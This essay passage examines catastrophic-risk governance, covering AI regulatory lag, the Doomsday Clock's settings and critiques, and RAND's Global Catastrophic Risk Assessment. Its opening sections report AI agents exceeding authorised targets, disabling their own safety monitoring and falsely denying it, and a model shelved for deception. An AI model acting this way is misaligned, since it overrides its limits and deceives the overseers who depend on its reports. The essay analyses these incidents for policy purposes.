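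The companies changed their own practices sooner. OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face attack, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it exceeds its permissions. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This is an improvement, although a test modelled on one known failure is a weak guide to other failures. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two later cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied having done so.

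OpenAI's next decision is the best example of voluntary policy working. In September, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) mentions more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. SB 53 may have added a little pressure, since it requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but developers write those frameworks and can change them.

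On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated company network, without help, in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The test was easier than a real attack would be, because the institute had turned the safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result still supports OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for the models' cyber abilities.

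The institute cannot block a release, and GPT-6.2 Astra was already on sale when the institute published the result. The main barriers to criminal misuse of the model are therefore OpenAI's safeguards and its limits on access to Astra's advanced cyber features.

That barrier may not last long. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models trail the best closed models in cyber capability by six to seven months. If the gap holds, a model with cyber capability close to GPT-6.2 Astra's will be freely available by mid-2027, and no company will be able to enforce safeguards on it. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act immediately, most of its measures would not take effect until mid-2028.

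### Whether the lag matters

Governments can sometimes act quickly on AI by using existing law. In June 2026, the US government used long-standing export controls to restrict Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* explains that Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on the model's cyber abilities. The order barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not tell them apart from American users. *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic restored access on 30 June, after working with the government on a system to detect attempts to get around the safeguards.

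Other existing laws are also being applied to AI. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act in January 2026, after sexually explicit fakes made with the Grok chatbot appeared on the platform. The Hugging Face attack has led to a lawsuit. Both cases support Dickinson's view that courts and existing statutes can deal with many new harms, though they do not resolve the objection that nobody can pay damages for a global catastrophe.

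Slow adoption may limit the harm as well. One of the three views that *Converging Risks* describes is that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread through society gradually, as electricity did, giving institutions time to adapt. This view has decent support. Epoch AI tried six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own everyday work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

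The argument applies better to accidents inside banks and hospitals than to attacks on them. A hospital may need years to approve an AI system, while a criminal can use one the day it is released. Slow adoption could make matters worse if it delays defenders more than attackers.

Critics of early regulation point out that rules carry risks of their own. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, argues that making developers prove safety in advance would deprive society of technologies that reduce existing dangers and prevent people from learning by trial and error. He cites nuclear power, among other examples, as a technology that regulation held back. He prefers informal norms and constant communication between governments and developers, and regards global bans as futile because rival states would not obey them. He accepts precaution for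 a few uses, such as automated policing with facial recognition.

The record so far partly supports Thierer. The AI Act as first drafted would have regulated the wrong things, and a faster legislature would have passed it in that form. For 18 days, the order on Fable 5 shut out anyone using the model to find and fix weaknesses. But these objections apply mainly to approvals, bans and detailed product rules. They are much weaker against duties to report incidents or let outsiders test a model, because those duties block very little.

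The opposite worry is that informal norms will not survive competition. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) warn that without enforceable rules, companies may cut corners on safety to get ahead. They see voluntary commitments as a stopgap until regulation is ready. OpenAI's decision to shelve a flagship model during a commercial race is evidence against the strongest version of this worry, that competition defeats every commitment.

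A single company breaking its safety commitments may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies have models capable of causing one, and that each independently has a 95% chance of keeping its commitments in any given year. The chance that at least one company breaks them is 23% in the first year and 72% over five years. A law could not eliminate this risk, but it could make breaking a commitment expensive and, just as important, visible.

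Outsiders currently see rather little. METR examined how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic and was free to publish its main conclusions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic explained that the information could help other AI developers. That is a reasonable commercial motive, but the redaction is also an example of competition making a voluntary check less useful.

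Bengio and colleagues propose rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows, so a legislature would need to act only once, however many doublings followed. The AI Act already has a crude automatic trigger, since it presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Computing power is easy to count but is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A trigger based on capability would track the danger more closely but be much harder to apply. If the law had set the threshold at 40-hour tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been either far below it or far above it, depending on how the regulator scored cheating.

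### Evidence that lag causes catastrophic risk

The incidents of 2026 show that AI agents can break into real systems before enforceable rules cover them, but not that this delay makes a global catastrophe more likely. The Australian prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed no harm close in scale to the death of a tenth of humanity.

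The absence of a catastrophe so far is not very reassuring either. ChatGPT has been public for four years. At the usual 95% confidence level, four years without a catastrophe rule out only an annual risk above 53%. Nobody believes the risk is that high, so the record does not help in choosing between the views people hold.

Researchers could learn more from smaller incidents if they knew how quickly incidents become rarer as the damage increases. For example, if 1,000 incidents a year each do $10,000 of damage, and every tenfold increase in damage makes incidents three times as rare, a $10 billion incident will happen more than once a year. If every tenfold increase makes them thirty times as rare, one will happen about once in 700,000 years. Researchers might be able to distinguish between these patterns with a few years of complete reports, but extending either pattern to a disaster larger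 than any on record would still be a guess.

Researchers would also have to separate the effect of the rules from other influences on incidents. They could compare serious incidents before and after August 2026, when EU enforcement began, but OpenAI rewrote its tests at about the same time, and companies sell the same models in Europe as elsewhere. It might be better to compare developers that a regulator can inspect with those it cannot, adjusting for how capable their models are. If the inspected companies had fewer severe incidents, regulatory lag would look like a cause of harm. If severe incidents stayed rare in both groups while capability kept doubling, the case that the lag is dangerous would be weaker.

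Nearly all of this requires mandatory incident reporting by companies. Such reporting would be useful even to people who think the danger is exaggerated, because it is the most likely source of evidence for their view.

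## The Doomsday Clock

Without complete records of incidents, any overall verdict on catastrophic risk has to rely on judgement. The best-known verdict is the Doomsday Clock, a picture of a clock face on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a nonprofit magazine that Albert Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer and scientists from the University of Chicago founded in 1945, announces each January how far the hands are from midnight. In January 2026 it put them at 85 seconds, closer than ever.

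The Clock combines old dangers that governments have managed for decades with newer ones from AI and biotechnology. If new technology had outweighed the gains in managing risk, the Clock is one place experts might have recorded it.

### How the Bulletin sets the time

The artist Martyl Langsdorf, who drew the Clock for the cover of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1947, chose its first setting for its appearance rather than to indicate risk. The Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time* recounts that Langsdorf put the hands at seven minutes to midnight because that "suited my eye". Until his death in 1973, the magazine's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, decided every change after talking to colleagues. The board of directors then took over. The Science and Security Board, whose members specialise in nuclear risk, climate change and new technology, now makes the decision in consultation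 with a board of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates.

The Science and Security Board meets twice a year, according to Popular Science's *The Doomsday Clock is now closer to midnight than ever before*. In Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again*, the journalist Michael Lemonick reports that John Mecklin, the Bulletin's editor, told him the clock's setting was the best judgement of top experts and did not come from an equation. Asked how the experts reach it, Mecklin replied, "We don't reveal the exact specifics".

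The board publishes its reasons at some length but never says how much weight each one carries, and the weights can determine whether technological disruption outweighs gains elsewhere. Suppose, with invented scores out of ten, that nuclear danger falls from 8 to 6, climate danger stays at 6 and danger from AI rises from 2 to 5. The total rises from 16 to 17, so the added danger from AI outweighs the nuclear gain. If nuclear danger counts double, the total falls from 24 to 23. Outsiders cannot tell which weighting is closer to the board's thinking, and its members may not agree on one.

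### From 17 minutes to 85 seconds

| Year | Time to midnight | Main reasons the Bulletin gave |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 17 minutes | START I and withdrawal of short-range weapons |
| 1995 | 14 minutes | Stalled disarmament, poorly guarded ex-Soviet sites |
| 1998 | 9 minutes | Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests |
| 2002 | 7 minutes | US rejection of arms treaties, fear of nuclear terrorism |
| 2007 | 5 minutes | North Korean nuclear test, climate change |
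| 2010 | 6 minutes | Arms talks, Copenhagen climate conference |
| 2012 | 5 minutes | Lack of progress on weapons and climate |
| 2015 | 3 minutes | Nuclear modernisation, weak climate policy |
| 2017 | 2.5 minutes | Reckless nuclear rhetoric, disregard for expertise |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | Nuclear threats between the US and North Korea |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Retreat from negotiation, information warfare |
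| 2023 | 90 seconds | War in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Continuing failure to change course |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Great-power rivalry, "failure of leadership" |

AI and biotechnology are not the main reason for any of these moves. The closest case is 2020, when the board said online information warfare made nuclear war and climate change harder to deal with.

The 1991 move, from 10 minutes to 17, is still the largest. The Bulletin's editorial *A new era* (1991) explains that the designers of the Clock had given it a range of only 15 minutes, expecting never to need more. Board members disagreed at first about how far to move the hand. But they had an unusual amount of good news, including the treaty, the withdrawals and a failed hardline coup in Moscow, and little bad news.

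By 2002 the Clock had lost ten of those 17 minutes, almost entirely for nuclear reasons, even though nuclear arsenals had shrunk faster in the 1990s than in any other decade. The Bulletin evidently gave less weight to the fall in warheads than to the new nuclear tests and the treaties that governments rejected or never negotiated.

In 2007 the board widened the Clock's scope. It judged the dangers of climate change "nearly as dire" as those of nuclear weapons, according to the press release *Doomsday clock moves forward 2 minutes* (2007). In the same release the astronomer Martin Rees warned that new technologies in the life sciences could also end civilisation. The board did not say how much of the two-minute move came from events such as North Korea's test and how much from counting more dangers. UNEP's warming projections have the same problem when the method changes, but UNEP can say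 how many tenths of a degree the new method accounts for.

The only move away from midnight since 1991 came in 2010. Scientific American's *Making Good Time* reports that board members credited President Obama's election with much of the progress, including new arms talks with Russia. They also welcomed the Copenhagen conference, where rich and developing countries all accepted responsibility for their emissions. These were mostly promises, and the Bulletin warned that it could move the hands forward again if governments broke them.

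The board returned the Clock to five minutes to midnight in 2012, after what the Bulletin's executive director called "very difficult deliberations", according to Physics Today's *Doomsday clock is moved nearer to zero hour* (2012). By then the talks had produced New START, and the board's chair counted likely further cuts to the American arsenal among the positive trends. One of the sponsors complained that Washington and Moscow had not pursued the further arms control they had promised. So the board moved the Clock closer to midnight even though the main nuclear progress it had anticipated in 2010 had happened. It seems to respond to whether things are improving at least as much as to how dangerous they are.

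In 2016, the board came closest to explicitly weighing gains against losses. Iran had agreed to limits on its nuclear programme, and nearly 200 countries had adopted the Paris Agreement. In *It is still three minutes to midnight* (2016), the board praised both as major achievements but left the clock unchanged because bad news had "offset, at least," the good. The bad news, all of it nuclear or climate-related, included tension between Russia and the West, new weapons programmes, record heat and pledges too weak to meet the Paris goals.

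The board discussed new technology separately, in a short passage near the end of that statement. It was worried that society's ability to control dual-use science lagged behind the science itself, and it repeated its advice from the previous year to strengthen the institutions that regulate new technology. It did not say that this lag had offset any gains in managing risk.

The board's language about technology later grew much stronger. In *A new abnormal* (2019), it called the international effort to manage AI, synthetic biology and cyber sabotage "grossly insufficient" and described AI as advancing at a "largely unmanaged pace", but it left the Clock at two minutes to midnight.

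In January 2024, after the first full year of ChatGPT, the Clock stayed at 90 seconds to midnight. The press release (Starkey, 2024) said governments had made "only feeble efforts" to control fast-moving technologies. The full statement, *A moment of historic danger* (2024), was more cautious and called the idea of existential risk from AI "highly contested". The board wrote that connecting ChatGPT to a nuclear launch button would threaten humanity, but that the threat would come from the weapons. It also welcomed early steps towards regulation, including the EU's proposed rules and an executive order by President Biden.

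*Closer than ever* (2025) lists more evidence of both progress and danger. Renewables made up 86% of the world's net new power capacity in 2023, investment in low-carbon energy had risen 17% to almost $1.8 trillion, and there had been no calamitous new nuclear developments. But emissions were still rising and arms control was collapsing. Oversight of high-security biological laboratories was not keeping up with their construction, and AI had made it more likely that terrorists or states could design new biological weapons. The board moved the hands one second closer to midnight, the smallest change ever, and asked readers to treat it as a sign of extreme danger.

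### The reasons for 85 seconds

The nuclear section of the 2026 statement is mostly about conflict between states. The 2025 fighting in Ukraine, between India and Pakistan, and over Iran's nuclear sites involved nuclear-armed countries. After Israel and the United States bombed the Iranian sites, it was unclear what had happened to more than 400 kg of highly enriched uranium, enough for several weapons. Some American allies in Europe and Asia were discussing nuclear weapons of their own, and New START was about to expire. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists concluded that 2025 had ended with "no reassuring nuclear developments".

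On climate, the board cited record sea levels, carbon dioxide at one and a half times its pre-industrial level, and more than 60,000 heat-related deaths in Europe for the third time in four years. It called the political response "profoundly destructive" and accused the Trump administration of essentially declaring war on renewable energy. The main statement does not mention the growth of solar and wind power, which the board had called impressive a year earlier, or the falling odds of extreme warming. That is a serious omission for anyone using the Clock to judge catastrophic risk, because the most extreme outcomes matter most.

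The biology section lists four dangers. Two come from new technology: mirror life, for which governments still had no plan, and AI that could help design pathogens. The other two are suspected state weapons programmes and the decline of public health agencies in the United States. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists considered this last danger perhaps the most immediate.

In its section on disruptive technology, the board worried about AI in military command, especially nuclear command, and about AI-generated disinformation that makes it harder for societies to agree on facts. It criticized the Trump administration for revoking the executive order on AI safety. But the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also noted that AI had helped scientists predict the structure of proteins, and that the EU's AI Act had come into force, though under American and industry pressure to weaken it. The same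 section covers Golden Dome, which also appears among the nuclear reasons.

By the board's account, there were hardly any gains in 2025 for AI to outweigh. Most of its statement describes earlier gains being undone, such as an arms treaty about to lapse, climate policies being reversed and a safety order revoked. The board blamed leaders and the rise of nationalist autocracies for this. The board says AI makes several of the dangers worse, and AI may account for some of the four-second change, since the board doesn't publish how much weight it gives each threat. But the nuclear and climate sections would be almost the same if AI did not exist.

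The board wrote all this before AI agents broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026. It is due to announce its next decision in January 2027.

### Criticisms of the Clock

Lemonick complains that the Clock measures how worried the board is. A nuclear war could happen within hours, while the Greenland ice sheet would take a century or more to melt, so a "minute" could mean anything from a day to a hundred years. Rachel Bronson, the Bulletin's president at the time, acknowledged in an essay for the Kroc Institute (2023) that adding climate change had confused some people for this reason. She defended the decision by arguing that nobody can tell whether humanity is at greater risk than before by looking at nuclear weapons alone.

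Bronson is right about that. The board could fix the difference in timescales by estimating how likely each catastrophe is within, say, 50 years and how many people it would kill. It has never published either estimate, so a move of the hands could mean that a disaster has become more likely, that it would be worse, or that the board has lost confidence in the people in charge.

The change of scope is harder to correct. The Clock stood at three minutes to midnight in both 1984 and 2015, but the 2015 setting covers dangers that the 1984 setting mostly left out. *Five minutes to midnight ... but there's still time to act* (Peace News, 2007) quotes the Bulletin's board as saying that it had also examined other human-made threats "in past deliberations", and the reasons for the 1980 setting already included terrorism and the gap between rich and poor countries. This makes 2007 less of a sharp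 break, but it also means that the scope was never fixed.

The people who set the clock and the procedure they use have changed too, so comparisons over decades are very weak. The clock stayed at seven minutes to midnight from 1960 to 1963, through the Cuban missile crisis, and then moved back to 12 minutes. It stood at three minutes in 1986, when the world had almost six times as many warheads as it has now. It would be unreasonable to conclude from the settings that an ordinary day in 2026 is more dangerous than the worst day of October 1962. The Bulletin nevertheless declared in 2020 that the world was more dangerous than it had ever been, "even at the height of the Cold War".

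Critics also point out that the Clock is nearly always close to midnight. Discover's *What is the Doomsday Clock and why should you care* notes that this had been so for 75 years. Decades without a catastrophe are weak evidence against the Clock, because they are compatible with a substantial annual risk. The more serious problem is that the board never gives a probability, so no number of safe years could prove it wrong.

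The clock's hands are also now so close to midnight that the board has been moving them by seconds since 2020, as Lemonick had wondered in 2016 whether it would eventually have to. Moves this small are almost impossible to interpret. In absolute terms, the four-second move in 2026 was one-fifteenth of the minute gained in 2010, but as a share of the time left before each move, it was 4.5% against 20%, a much smaller difference. The board has not said which measure it intends.

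Conservative critics think the Clock presents political views as science. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Doomsday Clock Is Wrong* (2020) blames an "overwhelmingly liberal interpretation of world events", and The American Spectator's *The Doomsday Clock Is Running on Politics, Not Science* (2026) compares the announcements to a political performance. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why the 'Doomsday Clock' says, we're still 3 minutes from midnight* mentions a related doubt about whether experts in physics and climate are qualified to judge world politics.

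The doubt about qualifications is weak, because the people involved in 2019 included a former US defence secretary, William Perry, and several specialists in nuclear policy. Simple party bias does not fit the record well either, since six of the eight moves away from midnight came under Republican presidents. But the settings depend on contested views about policy. The board treats arms treaties as gains and missile defence as a danger. Someone who believes that interceptors discourage attacks could move the hands the other way in response to the same events in 2025.

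The last charge is that the Clock serves advocacy, and it clearly does. The Associated Press story in Newsday (2026) calls the Bulletin "a science-oriented advocacy group", although the Bulletin describes itself as a media organisation. Its statements end with demands, such as that Congress repudiate Trump's policy on renewable energy. Advocacy is a respectable use for a symbol, but it gives the board a reason to avoid reassuring anyone. When the board left the hands unchanged in 2016, 2019 and 2024, it told readers each time not to take comfort. The board has not moved the hands back since 2010. This may reflect a more dangerous world or a reluctance to announce good news, and the settings alone cannot show which.

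### A symbol used as a measurement

The Bulletin accepts much of this. Bronson told the Washington Post that the Clock is "not a model spitting out a number". The Dispatch's *Threat Level Midnight Forever* quotes her remark, then argues that the Clock's image encourages people to forget that. The board's chair, Daniel Holz, said in *Doomsday Clock set at 89 seconds to midnight* (2025) that the purpose was to start a global conversation. The Clock does well by that standard because every move makes headlines around the world, but it is much harder to show that the headlines have changed any government's policy.

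*The Doomsday Clockwork* (Benedict, 2017) answers common questions about the Clock for the Bulletin. The Bulletin's explainer, as copied on the website TRANSCEND, says the Clock is "not a forecasting tool" and compares the Bulletin to a doctor making a diagnosis. The board looks at data such as warhead numbers, carbon dioxide levels and ocean acidity, and at whether governments keep their agreements. The comparison fairly describes how the board works, but nobody can check the Clock's setting of 85 seconds to midnight the way they can check a diagnosis. A diagnosis can turn out to be wrong, and a second doctor can examine the same patient using the same definitions.

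The Clock is most informative over a year or two, when the board and its scope stay roughly the same. A forward move then means that a well-informed group thinks the situation has got worse, and others can dispute its published reasons. That is some evidence that total risk was rising in 2025, but it does not measure how fast, so it cannot help to find a break-even point.

An unchanged setting is even harder to interpret. It could mean that little happened, or that a large gain and a large new danger cancelled out. The second case matters most for judging whether technological disruption can outweigh gains in risk management. In 2016, readers could tell the difference only because the board explained its decision in writing. Separate settings for nuclear weapons, climate, biology and AI would show the difference every year, especially if the board also published how far its members disagreed.

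## The US government's Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment

In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, RAND researchers Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) separately rated six dangers for the US government: nuclear war, climate change, pandemics, AI, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts. They concluded that total risk has been rising and will probably keep rising over the next decade, although they never added the six together.

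### The 2022 act

Congress ordered the assessment in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which it passed in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill. The Senate bill behind it, U.S. Congress' *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), originally proposed an interagency committee. The more modest final law requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment with more than a dozen departments and agencies, and gives the secretary no new powers beyond that coordination.

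The U.S. Code defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of serious harm to civilisation worldwide, but limits existential risk to human extinction. Under these definitions, a permanent worldwide tyranny, which Ord counts as existential, would be only a catastrophic risk.

The act required a first report within a year and requires another every ten years. Each must include expert estimates of cumulative catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. Two such estimates, made ten years apart by the same method, would do much to show whether new dangers are growing faster than the gains in managing risk. RAND's report contains no such estimate, and its list of completed activities omits this requirement. The report came out in October 2024, ten months after the deadline, and does not necessarily reflect the department's views.

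### How RAND assessed the hazards

Willis and colleagues reviewed existing unclassified research instead of surveying experts or building new models. They searched for peer-reviewed articles from January 2013 to September 2023, so their search for evidence on AI ended less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. The main database produced 625 articles, of which 251 were about climate change, 88 about AI and only 16 about supervolcanoes.

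For each hazard, the assessment describes how a catastrophe could unfold and sorts its consequences into four kinds: deaths, damage to ecosystems, breakdown of economies and governments, and reduced human capability, such as loss of bodily health or of control over one's surroundings. Counting deaths alone would miss a disaster that killed relatively few people but brought society to a halt.

One of RAND's thresholds for a global catastrophe is 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, taken from a paper submitted to UNDRR. The influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 meets that threshold. Stauffer and colleagues set theirs at 10% of the world's population, about 800 million deaths today, which is 80 times as high. A rise in what RAND calls global catastrophic risk could therefore come largely from a higher chance of disasters that other researchers would not count.

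The researchers have medium confidence in what they know about recovery from a catastrophe, because history offers some examples, but low confidence about whether a catastrophe would lead to the collapse of civilisation. They stress that low confidence means today's best understanding could easily change, not that the probability is low.

Risk analysts often multiply an event's probability by its consequences. Willis and colleagues give probabilities where they can but do not base the assessment on them, partly because the evidence for several hazards is too limited. AI, for example, has no precedent, and they doubt that even carefully structured expert surveys could make up for that. The six hazards also arise from such different processes that comparing them mainly by probability would "submerge more information than it would reveal".

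The first reason is much better than the second. An analyst can put unlike risks on one scale and still show how they differ, by giving a range for each and describing the evidence beside it. The researchers compare "storylines" instead of probabilities, tracing each hazard from its causes to its effects. A good storyline helps planners see where they could intervene and which causal links they understand least, but they cannot use it to judge whether one risk is larger than another.

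### The findings

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | 300 m across: every 100,000 years; 3 km: every 10 million years | Geological record and astronomy | Constant or decreasing |
| Supervolcanoes | Every 15,000 years | Clear that they erupt, less clear what the global effects would be | Constant |
| Nuclear war | Negligible to over 80% this century | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Increasing |
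| Climate change | Warming above 4°C: under 1% | Good on near-term temperatures, weak on tipping points | Increasing |
| Pandemics | No single figure | Strong for natural ones, little for accidents and engineered ones | Increasing |
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Very little | Increasing, by an unknown amount |

Asteroid risk may fall because astronomers have become better at finding dangerous objects and NASA has tested a way to deflect them. Supervolcano risk stays the same because nobody can prevent an eruption and there is no organised international effort to watch for one.

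The risks are rising mostly because of human activity. Nuclear-armed states are adding weapons and distrust each other more, which makes new arms control agreements harder to reach. Pandemics become more likely as people travel more and are exposed to new animal diseases, and as biotechnology makes biological weapons easier to build. On climate, Willis and colleagues expect cleaner technology to help too slowly to keep total risk from rising within ten years. They put the chance of warming above 4°C even lower than the 2% that Hausfather and colleagues found under roughly current policies.

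The Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment lists AI risk as increasing because the technology is advancing, but describes the pace and limits of the change as deeply uncertain. Much of the danger it describes is indirect. AI could make nuclear war or a pandemic more likely, or destabilise governments and infrastructure. In the worst case, people could lose control of their own future.

The best numbers are for the hazards that are changing least. If a supereruption happens every 15,000 years on average, the chance of one in 30 years is 0.2%. A nuclear risk of 80% over a century is about 38% over 30 years if the hazard rate is constant. The cumulative estimate Congress wanted might have ranged from about 0.2% to 38%, even before including pandemics or AI. (These are not quite risks of global catastrophe, since a small nuclear war or an eruption with little sulphur would do less harm.) A range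 that wide would have been little use for finding a break-even point.

A new danger could easily cancel the gains from planetary defence. Eliminating the threat from 300-metre asteroids would remove an annual risk of 0.001%. A rise in the annual chance of nuclear war from 0.5% to 0.501% would cancel that gain, and a nuclear war would probably kill far more people than an asteroid that devastated one country.

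### Whether total risk is rising

RAND can conclude that total risk is rising without adding up the individual risks, because finding the direction of a total takes less evidence than finding its size. If four risks rise and the only one that falls is tiny, the total rises whatever weight each one has. RAND's conclusion therefore does not depend on hidden weights, unlike the setting of the Doomsday Clock.

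The conclusion depends on the directions assigned to the six risks, and some of those are uncertain. Willis and colleagues list pandemic risk as increasing in their table of trends, but write in the text that the extent of any overall increase is unclear because detection, vaccines and treatment are also improving. To use invented numbers, if the annual chance of a severe pandemic rose from 1% to 1.2% while better vaccines cut the average death toll by a quarter, expected deaths would fall by 10% even though pandemics became more frequent. Calling this risk "increasing" or "decreasing" therefore requires weighing the new danger against the gain, which the researchers don't quantify.

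The Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment defines net risk as what remains of a risk after counting both the measures against it and the benefits of whatever causes it. It draws attention to net risk for pandemics, climate change and AI. But including the benefits makes net risk a different measure from catastrophic risk. An AI system that cured many diseases could have a low net risk and still make a catastrophe more likely.

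RAND's finding also covers only the recent and near-term trend. The researchers do not compare today's total risk with the total in 1986, when nuclear arsenals peaked, or estimate how much risk will build up over a century. Their work is decent evidence that the world is getting more dangerous, but it doesn't show whether the new dangers since the Cold War outweigh the gains in managing risk.

### Technology and the other drivers

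Willis and colleagues name four factors that influence the risks, without ranking them: the rate and nature of technological change, the maturity of global governance, failures of human development, and interactions among the hazards.

Technology can both increase and reduce catastrophic risk. The biotechnology that could produce worse diseases also makes vaccines quicker to develop. AI could give more people the ability to start a pandemic, but it could also help design medicines and track asteroids. The Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment warns that overreliance on AI could escalate a conflict, and that AI pursuing the wrong goals could use enough resources to worsen climate change.

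The Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment describes regulatory lag without using the term. It says AI and biotechnology may bring threats for which norms and regulations do not exist or need updating. It also points to governance failures that have little to do with new technology, such as the poorly coordinated response to Covid-19 and insufficient cuts in carbon emissions. On human development, it cites a 2023 UN report that found weak progress on more than half of the world's development targets and no progress or a reversal on another 30%. It warns that such setbacks could reduce public trust in governments and make conflict more likely.

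Conflict is also central to how these risks interact. For example, a severe pandemic could raise the risk of war, and a world weakened by nuclear war might be unable to deflect an asteroid.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment lists advancing technology as the only reason for a rise in AI risk, and as one of several for pandemics. For nuclear war and climate change, it mainly lists conflict, proliferation, emissions and weak policy. This fits the history of arms control and climate policy, where political decisions did more than new inventions to undo earlier gains.

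AI is also the only hazard for which the researchers found no technical or logistical measures against catastrophic risk, which leaves governance and research. Their options include human oversight, the ability to withdraw a system that misbehaves, and a pause in development until safety protocols exist. They propose no measures for recovering from an AI catastrophe because they are too unsure what one would look like.

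### Choosing measures without agreed probabilities

Governments have to decide what to fund even if nobody can quantify the risks. One common method is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the option's benefit in each scenario by the probability of that scenario and adding up the results. Under deep uncertainty, there are no agreed probabilities to use in this calculation.

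Willis and colleagues recommend robust decision-making, an approach their co-author Robert Lempert helped to develop at RAND. Planners test a portfolio of measures against many plausible futures to find out where it fails. They prefer a portfolio that does acceptably well in all of these futures to one that is ideal for a single forecast, and they adjust it as they learn more. Measures that help with several hazards, such as civil defence, are especially attractive because they may also help in a disaster nobody foresaw.

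Suppose that a government can afford one of three programmes, and that the next catastrophe will be an epidemic, a nuclear war or something unforeseen. The table shows how many lives each programme would save, in millions, using invented numbers.

| Programme | Epidemic | Nuclear war | Unforeseen disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine factories | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Shelters | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Food stocks and spare hospital beds | 50 | 40 | 30 |

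One group of experts puts the chances at 60%, 30% and 10%. On that forecast, the vaccine factories save 60 million lives on average, the food and hospital programme 45 million, and the shelters 18 million. A second group puts the chances at 10%, 80% and 10%. On that forecast, the shelters save 48 million lives on average, the food and hospital programme 40 million, and the factories 10 million.

The food and hospital programme ranks second under both forecasts, so neither group would choose it. But it is the only programme that saves at least 30 million people whatever happens. A planner who cannot tell which group is right has a good reason to pick it.

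A defender of expected value would reply that the planner should average the two forecasts, which here leads to the same choice as the robust method. But expected value favours the vaccine factories if the planner puts more than two-thirds of the weight on the first forecast, while the robust choice stays the same. If the first forecast is right, the robust choice saves 15 million fewer lives in expectation than the factories would.

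Robust planning has its own weakness because its results depend on which scenarios planners choose. Adding a scenario in which food stocks and hospital beds are useless would remove the guarantee of saving 30 million lives. Deciding whether that scenario is plausible enough to include requires roughly judging its probability, which the method was supposed to avoid.

Calculating expected value also requires agreeing on whose lives to count. Willis and colleagues at RAND cite an estimate that 80 trillion people could live in the future. If all of them count equally, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion is worth 80,000 lives, which exceeds the value of many programmes certain to help people today. The political scientist Joseph Nye objected that such reasoning creates a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one". The RAND team looked for measures that both sides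 could accept.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), who criticise the dominant approach to studying existential risk, also consider expected-value decisions under uncertainty hard to justify. But they object to simple models that assess risk one threat at a time, and six of the ten chapters in RAND's report each cover a single hazard.

Willis and colleagues list missile defence among the ways to limit the damage from a nuclear war. It is a good example of a measure that needs a stress test, because it could also make a war more likely. They recommend robust planning but do not stress-test missile defence or any complete portfolio, so they do not show which plan is robust.

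### Roger Pielke's reading

Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, praises the report and is surprised that a government assessment does not identify climate change as an existential risk. He quotes a passage that compares climate deaths with a threshold of 25% of humanity, or about 2 billion people. The researchers knew of no published study suggesting that a single event could kill so many, and did not expect deaths over a whole century to reach that number either. Pielke worries more about dangers that few people are watching, as he thinks was true of pandemics before Covid-19.

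He reads the finding correctly, but it depends heavily on the threshold of two billion deaths. That is 200 times the 10 million that the researchers use elsewhere, so climate change could fall far short of it and still cause a global catastrophe by the lower threshold. They also call warming above 4°C potentially catastrophic. The finding also doesn't show that climate change gets too much attention, since that attention helped make the hottest outcomes less likely.

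Pielke also contrasts the report with the US National Climate Assessment, which he says the White House organised under heavy influence from political appointees and activist groups. He thinks RAND's report is better because RAND is independent. However, only the assessment is independent, because the act leaves the follow-up to the department and FEMA.

### What the government has done since

The act requires the department to add an annex to federal emergency plans, with a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe. The planners must assume that infrastructure has failed, state and local governments can barely function, and the armed forces can do little to help. FEMA must test the strategy in a national exercise within a year after the annex is added, and the department must report to Congress within a year of the exercise.

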